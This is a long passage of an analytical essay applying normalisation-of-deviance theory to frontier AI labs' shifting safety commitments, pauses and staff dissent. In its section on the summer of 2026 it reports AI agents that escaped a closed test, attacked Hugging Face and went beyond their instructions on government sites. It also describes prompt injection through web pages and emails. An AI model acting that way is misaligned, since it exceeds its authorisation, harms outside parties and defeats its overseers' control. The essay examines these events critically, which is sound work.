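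Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had objected most strongly to the launch, told Vaughan, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, since six months before the accident he had warned in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order". Vaughan plays this down because "catastrophe" was an official category that NASA applied to more than 700 parts. But in the same memo Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear", which was not official terminology. At least one person inside the process had noticed where it was going, and Vaughan's account is better at explaining why others did not listen than why he spoke.

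### Why nobody stopped it

In *System Effects*, Vaughan describes how warning signs stopped alarming engineers. A flight with damage was often followed by one without, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. They attributed some of the worst damage to unusual conditions that seemed unlikely to recur, such as a record cold spell. When damage became frequent, it looked like normal operation.

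Money and deadlines mattered too. NASA stopped flying to repair faults that clearly threatened the shuttle, but it would not delay the schedule for ambiguous ones. One manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on parachutes, because a failed parachute meant losing an expensive booster at sea, whereas "we were just eroding O-rings".

People higher up could not easily correct the engineers' judgement because they relied on the engineers for information. A risk assessment that started as a thick packet of charts and a day of argument might be down to two pages and ten minutes by the time it reached the top review. Vaughan calls this *structural secrecy*, since the organisation's structure hid the seriousness of the problem even though nobody was keeping it secret.

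In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after insulating foam struck its wing. Foam had fallen off on many earlier flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that engineers had accepted the foam in much the same way as the burnt rings. It compared their record of past damage to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to hold larger problems. Seventeen years had passed since the first loss and most of the leaders had changed, which suggests that the process did not depend on a few reckless people. But Vaughan worked on the board's staff, so the report does not independently confirm her theory.

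Both investigations also started from a disaster. NASA accepted known flaws in many parts that never destroyed a shuttle, but those cases don't get book-length studies. Without knowing how often organisations accept a flaw and turn out to be right, we cannot tell from NASA's two accidents how dangerous the habit is in general.

### Rasmussen's account of drift

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, gave a more general account in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured everyday work as moving around inside a space bounded by bankruptcy, unbearable workload and accidents. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do their jobs to avoid exhaustion. Over time, both adjustments tend to push the work towards an accident, though nobody wants one.

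People know what things cost and how tired they are, but they usually can't see how close an accident is. Backup protections make the danger even harder to see. If a researcher skips one precaution, the others normally prevent any harm, so she concludes that the one she skipped was unnecessary. Her colleagues may be drawing the same conclusion about the other precautions.

A frontier lab in a race faces strong pressures of both kinds. An engineer's job there might include checking code that an AI system has written. The system produces far more than she can read, and colleagues who check only a sample finish sooner, so she starts sampling too. If another team relies on her checks while she relies on its tests, the lab may have much less protection than she or the other team thinks.

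Rasmussen's model is easier to apply than to test, because nobody can measure how close an organisation is to the limit of safe operation until something goes wrong. In the model, a company moves towards that limit whether the precaution it drops is useless or vital. He thought that organisations should make the limit visible and teach people to cope near it, because campaigns urging them to be careful would only work against constant pressure. For AI, making the limit visible would require tests that reveal a dangerous capability well before it can do serious damage.

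### How newcomers learn what is normal

The management researchers Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand studied outright wrongdoing, such as bribery and fraud, in *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations* (2003). They argued that three processes sustain it. *Institutionalisation* turns a single corrupt act into a routine that people follow without much thought. *Rationalisation* supplies shared excuses, many of them similar to the forms of moral disengagement that Bandura described. *Socialisation* teaches newcomers to accept the routine and the excuses, often by starting them on something minor.

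These supports strengthen one another. A new employee who is uneasy about a practice sees that it is routine, hears a good explanation from colleagues she admires, and wants to fit in. Eventually, people "may be unable to see the inappropriateness of their behaviors", as Ashforth and Anand write in a line quoted by Gino and Bazerman (2009) in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*. According to Vaughan, newcomers at NASA who objected could also give way once they learned that "this is the way we do it here".

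Companies teach newcomers good habits in the same way as bad ones, but fast growth makes it easy to lose an old standard. If a lab doubles its staff every year, at most one employee in eight will have been there three years earlier. The rest can't remember a promise that the lab quietly stopped keeping before they arrived, so they don't feel they have accepted anything worse than what they found when they joined.

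### Do small steps really make people accept more?

Gino and Bazerman tried to test this in the laboratory. In their first experiment, 76 people looked at pictures of a jar holding about $10 in pennies and approved or rejected estimates of the amount. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved. But a computer checked one decision in ten at random, and fined them $5 if they had approved an estimate that was off by more than 10%.

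For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the others, they rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the eleventh. Both groups then saw identical estimates for six rounds. The gradual group approved 52% of them and the abrupt group 24%. In a second experiment, 74 people went through the same process and then made their own estimates, which averaged $11.14 after the gradual rise and $10.23 after the sudden one.

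These results no longer deserve much weight. In February 2025 Max Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators report on their joint papers, that he had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study. It did not confirm the original result, and he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". He also wrote that he had never had the raw data and that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four studies. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding research misconduct in other papers. She denies misconduct.

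Welsh and colleagues studied people's own cheating in *The Slippery Slope* (2015) and argued that moral disengagement allows small lapses to grow. Big Think quotes figures that appear to come from this research. Half of the participants cheated for 25 cents a problem in the first round, and 60% cheated for $2.50 in the last. Among people whose first chance to cheat came in the last round, only about 30% did so for $2.50.

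The gradual group may have become more comfortable with dishonesty. But its members had also had two rounds to learn that cheating was possible and that nobody punished it, and that alone may explain the result. It is uncertain whether the result would hold up in a replication like the one that changed Bazerman's mind.

Köbis and colleagues found the opposite pattern in four experiments, reported in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017). People were more likely to commit serious bribery when the chance came all at once than when they had worked up to it through minor favours. Perhaps a single lapse is easier to excuse than a series. The laboratory evidence therefore doesn't establish that small steps lead people further than large ones. The record of the O-rings is better evidence that it can happen, though it comes from one organisation.

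### Drift or knowing compromise?

Edouard Harris, who interviewed lab staff for Gladstone AI, compared frontier development to Russian roulette. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission, had made the same comparison about NASA. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board rejected Feynman's comparison because someone playing Russian roulette knows he may be about to die, while NASA's staff judged each launch to be safe.

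By that reasoning, the comparison suits frontier labs better than it suited NASA. Evan Hubinger, who has publicly warned about extinction, clearly still sees the danger. Whether or not he is right to stay, he is doing so knowingly, so the normalisation of deviance describes his decision poorly.

Vaughan's idea applies better to smaller matters, such as how strange a test result must be before anybody investigates. A researcher can be fully aware of the overall danger and still not notice that her team checks less than it did a year ago. Talk of danger can also become routine. NASA's staff wrote the word "catastrophe" on forms so often that it stopped alarming them, and when they were really worried they spoke of "a bad day". Something similar may happen to AI researchers who casually discuss the odds of human extinction.

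The security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied the idea to AI products. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes his warning about companies that let AI systems act on text from strangers. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email, and a system that reads it may follow them. Most of the time nothing bad happens, so companies become less careful or drop human checks because "it worked last time".

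The companies Rehberger describes know even less about their risks than NASA did. NASA recovered the boosters after almost every flight and measured the burns. A company has nothing comparable to measure if no skilled attacker has ever targeted its AI assistant, and attackers will try harder once the assistant controls something worth stealing.

### Telling drift from open revision

Standards should sometimes change. A lab may find that one of its tests detects nothing useful, or that a risk is smaller than it thought. NASA had good reason to reclassify the shuttle booster joint in 1982, when tests convinced it that the backup ring might not work. It stopped classifying the joint as having a reliable backup, but three months later it waived the rule that required one.

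It helps to ask whether the people making a change named the old standard. NASA's reviewers mostly compared new damage with earlier damage. They might have found it harder to sign a statement that named the original standard, such as "We designed these rings never to meet hot gas, and we now accept 0.090 inches of erosion."

The people affected by an open revision also learn of it. NASA put its waivers in writing, but they were not widely known. John Young, the chief of the astronaut office, later called the joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about". Senior shuttle managers apparently did not know about the launch constraint either.

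The change should rest on new evidence about safety. A lab that drops a precaution because its rivals have dropped theirs may be honest about its reason, but that reason does not show that the precaution was unnecessary. This matters when judging the commitments that AI companies have changed. A run of releases without a catastrophe is also weak evidence, especially if each model is more capable than the last.

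Finally, someone outside the team that wants the change should be able to object and have a real chance of stopping it. Thiokol's engineers could object the night before the launch, but their managers could overrule them. Nobody had explained the risk to the astronauts, so they could not object to it.

A lab could do well on all of these points and still adopt practices its founders would have refused. If it openly cuts its testing time by 10% before each of ten releases, and gives a plausible reason each time, it will end up with about 35% of the original time. Anyone judging the tenth cut should compare the new testing time with the original as well as with the previous one.

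## Which commitments have AI companies changed, and how did they explain it?

An outsider can compare a company's latest practice with its first promise only if both are in writing. OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough of their commitments to allow this comparison, which the shuttle's astronauts could not make with NASA's standards. The outsider can then apply the same checks to the companies' changes as to NASA's waivers, starting with whether the company admitted what the old standard was.

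### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI made this promise because it feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

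OpenAI later offered this promise as a reason to trust it. *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the clause among the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

In April 2026 OpenAI published a new list of five principles, which leaves out the charter's promise to stop competing. The closest statement is in *Our principles*, where Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". OpenAI would therefore cooperate for a while and then carry on. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

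That is slightly overstated, because the charter on OpenAI's website still contains the clause. Altman did not write that the promise had ended, and he gave no reason for leaving it out, although he wrote that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change".

The promise was always easy to avoid, because OpenAI would decide which rivals counted as safety-conscious and how close they were. Few companies would announce that a competitor was both ahead of them and more deserving. Still, Altman could have openly revised the promise in one sentence, and OpenAI seems instead to have drifted away from it.

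### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to align AI systems smarter than people before anyone built them. It pledged 20% of its computing power to the work, which Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, called "not a trivial commitment" for a company whose main expense is computing. Ten months later the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute".

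OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its other research groups. That could have been sensible, since alignment researchers may have more influence when they work beside the people who build the products. But OpenAI did not explain what would happen to the team's 20% share of computing power, which outsiders cannot track without a team to receive it.

The pledge was also narrower than people tend to remember, because it covered only 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. If the company's total had then grown tenfold, OpenAI could have kept the pledge by giving the work 2% of the new total.

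Peter Salib, a law professor, thought the only explanations left were that OpenAI had stopped taking safety seriously or that the departing researchers and the directors who had tried to remove Altman in 2023 were "delusional". He doubted that OpenAI had simply changed its mind about the danger, because he thought ten months was far too short a time to decide that an existential threat no longer needed a team.

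He is right about the ten months, but he missed a third explanation. Managers can go on believing in a distant danger while giving each week's computing power to whichever product has a deadline. The result is the kind of drift that Rasmussen described. Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" fits this explanation at least as well as it fits a decision to abandon safety. OpenAI published no revised figure, and the public learned of the shortage of computing power because Leike, who was affected by it, resigned.

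### The profit cap and the word "safely"

OpenAI also used to limit how much its shareholders could earn. It explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that without a cap it might be tempted to "capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous. In 2025 it restructured into a more conventional for-profit company and removed the cap.

OpenAI's explanation was essentially that it needed money. It had already predicted in its 2018 charter that it would need "to marshal substantial resources", and in his new principles Altman defends buying huge amounts of computing power while revenue is still relatively small. The restructuring was done openly, over many months of public argument, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have gone to court to block it, obtained concessions before it went ahead. Hardly any other change described here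 faced an outsider with that much power.

But OpenAI's need for capital doesn't refute its earlier argument that unlimited returns would tempt a company to take catastrophic risks. If that was true in 2023, the temptation would be at least as strong once the sums were larger.

OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connects the removal with the company's restructuring. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, dates it to 2024, when OpenAI cut almost all of the text, leaving one sentence about benefiting all of humanity. The removal got a lot of attention, but it probably matters less than the change to the profit cap, because the charter still promises "safe and beneficial" AI and the new wording did not immediately require anyone at OpenAI to do anything differently.

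### Anthropic's promise to pause

Some of Anthropic's critics start with an earlier promise that the company would not push AI capabilities forward, but it is hard to establish whether anybody made that promise. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls raising the promise with many Anthropic employees. They often disputed that it had been made, and told him to hold the company to its Responsible Scaling Policy instead, because that commitment was explicit.

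Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, built on "if-then" rules. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to have stricter protections in place before going further. The protections came in numbered AI Safety Levels, such as ASL-2 and ASL-3. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text as saying that the framework "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind. As late as May 2025, the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

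Anthropic has revised the policy eight times. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists what changed each time, and these are the main changes that made it looser or stricter:

| Date | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full testing at least every six months, not every three; a model that could copy itself and survive unaided would trigger more tests, not automatic safeguards | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards |
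| March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | – |
| February 2026 | No more promise to pause whatever rivals do | Public risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |
| April 2026 | – | A trust that oversees the company can ask for outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
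| July 2026 | At least 200 employees see the unredacted risk reports, where previously all staff with regular clearance did | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted a public report |

Anthropic's policy page (2026) still listed the July version as current on 2 December.

Anthropic's record-keeping is much better than NASA's. When the company changes a rule, it usually names the old one and gives a plausible reason for the change. For instance, it moved from testing every three months to every six because teams were busy repeating tests when they could have been improving them.

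The change of May 2025 is harder to defend. Shortly before first using the ASL-3 protections that month, Anthropic changed the security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. According to the changelog, the standard didn't need to cover sophisticated insiders because the main danger was that large numbers of users would get round a model's safeguards, and the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger.

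Holden Karnofsky gives a different reason in his essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He helped invent this type of policy in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 to work on the company's own version. He writes that colleagues disagreed about whether ASL-3 was supposed to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model. In his view, that would have been "an unrealistic goal" in the time available.

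A company that is running out of time has a strong motive to conclude that a precaution it cannot take is unnecessary, although that conclusion may be correct. Anthropic offered an argument about the threat but no new measurement of it. Of the changes in the table, this one most resembles the O-ring reviews, in which engineers decided how much damage was acceptable only after finding some.

### The rewrite of February 2026

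Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 24 February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call it the policy's most significant update yet. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

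Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic needs time to match them. Neither covers a close race against less careful rivals, which is the situation Anthropic usually describes. In that case, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

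Announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for it:

- Tests had turned out to be less decisive than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but longer studies had not shown that the risk was high either. By the time such a study ended, more powerful models were available.
- Governments had done little, so the hope that they would step in as models became dangerous had not come true.
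- One company might be unable to meet the highest levels alone. The research organisation RAND had judged the strictest security standard "currently not possible".

Anthropic added that it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It would also have been a form of drift that few outsiders would have noticed, and the company could have said that it had never broken its promise. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving up the promise publicly.

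Anthropic and Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of its safety policy, give somewhat different reasons for the change. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* cites a company statement that attributed it to "heightened competition" and weak regulation, and the policy itself cites "a collective action problem". Karnofsky's main reason is flaws in the old policy's design. He says that the poor prospects for regulation were already known, and that he doesn't think of the race as a coordination problem.

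If competition was the reason for the change, Anthropic ought to restore the promise as soon as its rivals will make the same one, but it ought not to if the promise was badly designed.

Karnofsky argues that the old policy was likely to cause problems. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and he could see no way to have the required safeguards ready by then except by pausing, perhaps for years. He thought that if Anthropic paused alone on ambiguous evidence, it would look like a false alarm. He also admits that, as the company prepared for the next level, it felt as though "our risk assessment was subject to distortive pressure", presumably because a finding of danger could have halted much of the company's work.

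That is motivated reasoning, as described by someone inside the company. Karnofsky's answer was to make a finding of danger less disruptive for the company. Another would have been to leave the consequences unchanged and let someone with nothing to lose judge the danger. The new policy moves slightly in that direction by bringing in outside reviewers, but they can only comment.

Many of the replies on LessWrong were angry. One critic wrote that nobody has committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". He said Anthropic staff had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise. A third complained that hardly anyone had mentioned that Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, would become extremely rich when the company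 went public.

Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that it was easy to get the opposite impression, "and Anthropic is responsible for that". But he says he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom.

The history supports Karnofsky somewhat less than he suggests. The METR proposal of 2023 did include an escape clause for companies with reckless rivals, but a company using it would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its own development was no longer safe. Anthropic dropped its commitment without saying this. Karnofsky could answer that saying it would have been untrue, since he did not think the catastrophic risk from the models of February 2026 was high. But in that case, the company dropped its commitment before the emergency that the escape clause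 was meant for had arisen.

Anthropic was largely open about this revision, naming the old standard, announcing the change and explaining it at length. Evidence supports its point about ambiguous tests, but its point about competitors, even if true, doesn't show that a pause would be unnecessary. Nobody outside the company could have stopped the change, because the board approves revisions after consulting the trust. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers still considered the commitments broken, and that some now thought no lab's promises were worth anything.

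Anthropic has met at least one of the new public goals. In February it set out to build an internal system that would find ways round its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would do this by January 2027, but according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished on 6 October. However, Anthropic decided for itself that it had met the goal, and the goal never required it to hold back a model.

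### A limit kept at a cost

In the month it withdrew the promise to pause, Anthropic refused to give the American government unrestricted military use of its models because it wanted to keep its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Desmarais reports that federal agencies had to stop using Claude in March. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War on 28 February.

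Anthropic recovered some of the lost business when a number of users boycotted ChatGPT and moved to Claude, and by April investors valued the company at $800 billion, about the same as OpenAI. But Anthropic could hardly have counted on these gains when it refused, so the decision is good evidence that it will sometimes give up business to keep a limit.

Anthropic used the replaceability argument against pausing alone, yet it refused the military contract even though a rival was ready to take the work and took it almost at once. It is odd that the company made both decisions within weeks of each other, because the argument applied to the contract at least as well as to a pause.

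The two decisions are easier to reconcile if Anthropic cares most about staying at the frontier. If it refuses a contract, it loses a customer, even a very large one, but if it pauses for long, it could lose its place among the leading developers, and its whole strategy for making AI safer depends on that place. Such a company can be sincere about its limits and still be unable to keep any promise that would require it to fall behind. It is likely to keep limits on how people use its models more reliably than limits on how fast it builds them.

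### Did the alarm of summer 2026 last?

After OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic and Meta reported that their own models had also reached outside systems without authorisation. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) notes that only OpenAI's models had escaped a closed test, since Anthropic's and Meta's had internet access, in some cases by mistake.

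NASA reviewed a sign of danger and then launched again. These incidents show whether AI companies do the same, on a much shorter timescale.

| When | What the company paused | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks; its largest planned run, with no end date; some testing of Astra, then unreleased | Smaller training runs and evaluations continued; training of a model more powerful than Astra began on 28 August |
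| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models; its own tests, briefly; the riskier reinforcement learning, for several weeks | Outside tests resumed after about a month; most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk training had not |
| OpenAI, late September | Training of its latest models | The company set a condition for resuming, but no date |

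The details of OpenAI's first pause come from ABC News and from Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. The details of Anthropic's come from Mills and Sabin's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) and The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026).

Both companies gave similar explanations. OpenAI said its standards for monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the growing risks, and that it had slowed down to meet those standards. Anthropic said it needed time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the closed environments where it tests models. Anthropic had previously argued that there was no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its own safeguards.

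On a sceptical reading, the alarm lasted about a month. OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August, and Nolan reports that ten days later it began training a model "significantly more powerful" than Astra. By September most of the work had restarted, and Mills and Sabin write that neither company was stopping.

The changes a company makes after a pause are a more useful measure of its alarm than the length of the pause, because a company that fixes a fault quickly should restart quickly. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes new tools at both companies. OpenAI's monitoring alerts staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and automatically pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic's tool blocks anything that looks like an attempt to get out of a test, then calls a human. Both companies also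 agreed to outside investigations by METR. Together, these measures were a much stronger response than NASA's to the burnt O-rings.

Some of the measures the companies listed began before the summer's events, so they were not a response to them. Anthropic, for example, had started moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April.

The September pause is the best evidence that OpenAI's alarm had not faded. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI stopped training its latest models within hours of disclosing these incidents, even though they did not appear to have exposed any private information. If it had been getting used to such incidents, it should have reacted less strongly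 to them than to the attack on Hugging Face.

Anthropic's response also grew. In September Amodei wrote that every frontier company should behave as though the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. By November, according to his second essay, Anthropic had begun working with the embedded evaluators it had promised. It then delayed training its next model (Associated Press, *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

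However, both companies had other reasons to look careful. They were preparing to sell shares, and lawmakers and many of their own staff were pressing them to slow down. If they paused partly because people were watching, they may not do so again when public interest fades.

Pausing could become routine. OpenAI said in September that it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems came up. That may be a sensible forecast, and stopping when something goes wrong is safer than continuing, but NASA's launch constraint shows how this kind of safeguard can become a formality. If a two-week pause becomes the normal response to an AI system attacking somebody, staff may come to think of the attack as a scheduling problem. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad-hoc decisions to slow down".

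The alarm lasted from July to November, and the companies did more as time went on. But five months is too short to show whether they would respond the same way after many such incidents.

### What the record shows

Companies tend to drop or loosen a commitment shortly before it would seriously constrain them. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the month it first applied it. It also gave up its promise to pause, and said it was doing so "before we reach these higher levels". OpenAI's promise to help a rival disappeared from its principles when several companies thought they were close to building AGI, the technology the promise concerned.

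The cynical explanation is that companies make promises while they are easy to keep and drop them when they become hard. The innocent one is that nobody studies a rule closely enough to find its faults until they are about to use it. In both cases the rule changes shortly before it would apply, but a company that is only fixing faults should end up with a new rule about as demanding as the old one. Anthropic's promise to publish risk reports demands much less than its promise to stop.

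Any list like this one makes companies look worse than they are, because it mainly includes commitments that changed. Suppose a company makes 60 commitments and, over three years, loosens six, tightens six and leaves 48 alone. If journalists write only about the six it loosened, people who rely on their articles will conclude that the company breaks its promises, even though 90% of its commitments are as strong as before or stronger.

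Anthropic's changelog avoids part of this problem because it includes changes that no journalist would have reported, though like any changelog it leaves out the rules that stayed the same. Of the 11 changes it lists for October 2024, roughly six made a rule looser or less specific, three added a requirement, and two are hard to classify. On balance, the policy became more flexible.

Real drift often leaves no record, so it would be the opposite error to assume that a company with no documented changes has not drifted. Had Leike stayed at OpenAI and kept quiet, few outsiders would have known that his team was short of computing power. The best-documented changes are the ones that companies chose to announce, and they are the least likely to be drift. Anthropic is much easier to accuse of breaking its word than a company that never wrote its commitments down, because it keeps its old policies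 online with the changes marked.

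## Why do some leave or speak out while most stay and say little?

Outsiders learned that OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of computing power because Jan Leike resigned and said so. Most people at frontier labs have neither resigned in protest nor criticised their employer in public. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the standard account of this kind of choice. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (*exit*) or complain and try to improve it (*voice*). *Loyalty* is an attachment that makes them slower to leave, and often readier to complain if they expect anyone to listen.

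Hirschman noticed that exit (leaving) can weaken voice (complaining). He argued that Nigeria's railways stayed poor despite competition from lorries because the customers who cared most about good service sent their goods by road and stopped complaining. Suppose ten people on a lab's 40-person team regularly object to its safety practices, and six of them quit. Objectors' share of the team falls from 25% to 12%, and the managers hear fewer complaints without having fixed anything.

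OpenAI may have gone through something like this. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, several of OpenAI's most worried staff left in 2024, and Leike joined Anthropic the same month he resigned. Moves like these gather worried people at one company, which could explain part of the difference Jacob Coxon later described between OpenAI and Anthropic.

Unlike a customer who changes banks to escape bad service, a researcher who resigns from a lab still has to live with whatever it builds. Hirschman thought this gave people a reason to stay and argue. He also thought it could trap them, because the worse an organisation gets, the more its members may feel that only their presence prevents a disaster.

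Some American officials privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. James Thomson, a former White House official, wrote in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) that such people kept quiet to save their influence for a more important argument later, which he called the "effectiveness trap". When George Ball of the State Department did argue against the war, his colleagues made him their official devil's advocate. This meant Ball could feel that he had spoken up and his colleagues could feel that they had listened, while the war continued.

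Anthropic's staff can keep their jobs after saying in public that AI may kill everyone. This may be a sign of real openness, or the company may be treating its dissenters as the Johnson administration treated George Ball, whose objections to the Vietnam War were regularly heard but did not stop the escalation. An outsider could find out which by asking for examples of decisions that changed because someone objected.

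### What keeps people in place

Shares are the most obvious reason to stay. A company promises a new employee shares, but they *vest*, or become hers, in stages and only while she works there. At Anthropic, the first shares vest after six months, according to Coxon's interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*.

Anthropic began selling its shares to the public on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press reported, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, that the first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. The shares closed at about $97. At that price, a hypothetical researcher with a grant of 40,000 shares over four years would gain about $80,000 in shares for each month she stayed, on top of her salary.

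Vested shares have the opposite effect, since somebody who is already rich can afford to resign. Mills points out that earlier researchers who left labs over safety had mostly worked there for years and presumably collected their shares. If money is the main reason worried researchers stay, more of them should leave and explain why once they can sell. Companies usually make staff wait up to six months after a listing before selling, so evidence should start to appear in the first half of 2027. Only resignations over safety would count as evidence, since plenty of newly rich people will also leave just to enjoy the money.

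Until May 2024, OpenAI could use employees' shares to keep them quiet after they left. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it or reveal the promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, refused to sign although he thought his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

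Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he had not known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents that bore his signature and gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares and released most former staff from the promise.

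Altman's first point is weaker than it sounds, because a threat can keep people quiet without being carried out. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people signed and stayed silent, since the agreement barred them from mentioning that it existed. The episode is a reason to be careful with any argument that OpenAI must have been safe before 2024 because few former employees complained.

Anthropic had a similar but smaller problem. In July 2024 one of its founders acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses, and said the company would not enforce them. That October the company added a promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy that no such clause would stop people from raising safety concerns.

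Ordinary confidentiality rules still apply everywhere, for good reason, since a leaked model or security report could do real harm. But the rules also cover the test results and internal arguments that would make a warning convincing, so former employees who obey them can say they are frightened but often can't describe what they saw. Current employees who disclose too much risk their jobs. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team in April 2024, alleging he had leaked information. He said the document in question was harmless and that the company had earlier reprimanded him for taking security worries to its board. OpenAI denied firing him for raising concerns.

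Friendship probably matters a good deal, though there is less evidence about it. Zershaaneh Qureshi, interviewing Jasmine Sun for 80,000 Hours, described AI people who live together, read the same books and go to the same parties. Sun agreed that these communities are very insular. A researcher in such a community who accuses her lab of gambling with people's lives is also accusing her flatmates. She also has few formal ways to complain alongside her colleagues, since OpenAI, for example, has no recognised trade union.

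The low status of "doomers" may also keep people quiet, but Sun mainly describes investors and start-up founders using the word for people they consider pessimistic and opposed to progress. She thinks the label matters less inside the labs, where many people could fairly be called doomers and colleagues respect technical safety research. It therefore does little to explain why a worried engineer at Anthropic keeps quiet at work.

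It may do more to discourage people from becoming critics elsewhere. Sun says that journalists and policy experts also look down on people who take existential risk seriously, and that Marc Andreessen and David Sacks have helped persuade the American right that AI safety is a form of "woke" regulation. Independent work also pays much less than a lab job. Sun has watched many independent writers and policy advocates leave for the labs, where, she says, the public would rightly regard their advocacy as company lobbying. Each may gain some influence inside, but the public loses someone who could criticise the labs freely.

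### Kokotajlo, Leike and Sharma

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 hoping that it would behave more responsibly as it got closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He decided that it would not, and resigned in April 2024. Salib quotes him as saying he had "lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". He had no single scandal to report, but he could compare the company with the expectation he had formed before he arrived. People affected by gradual accommodation tend to lose such a basis for comparison.

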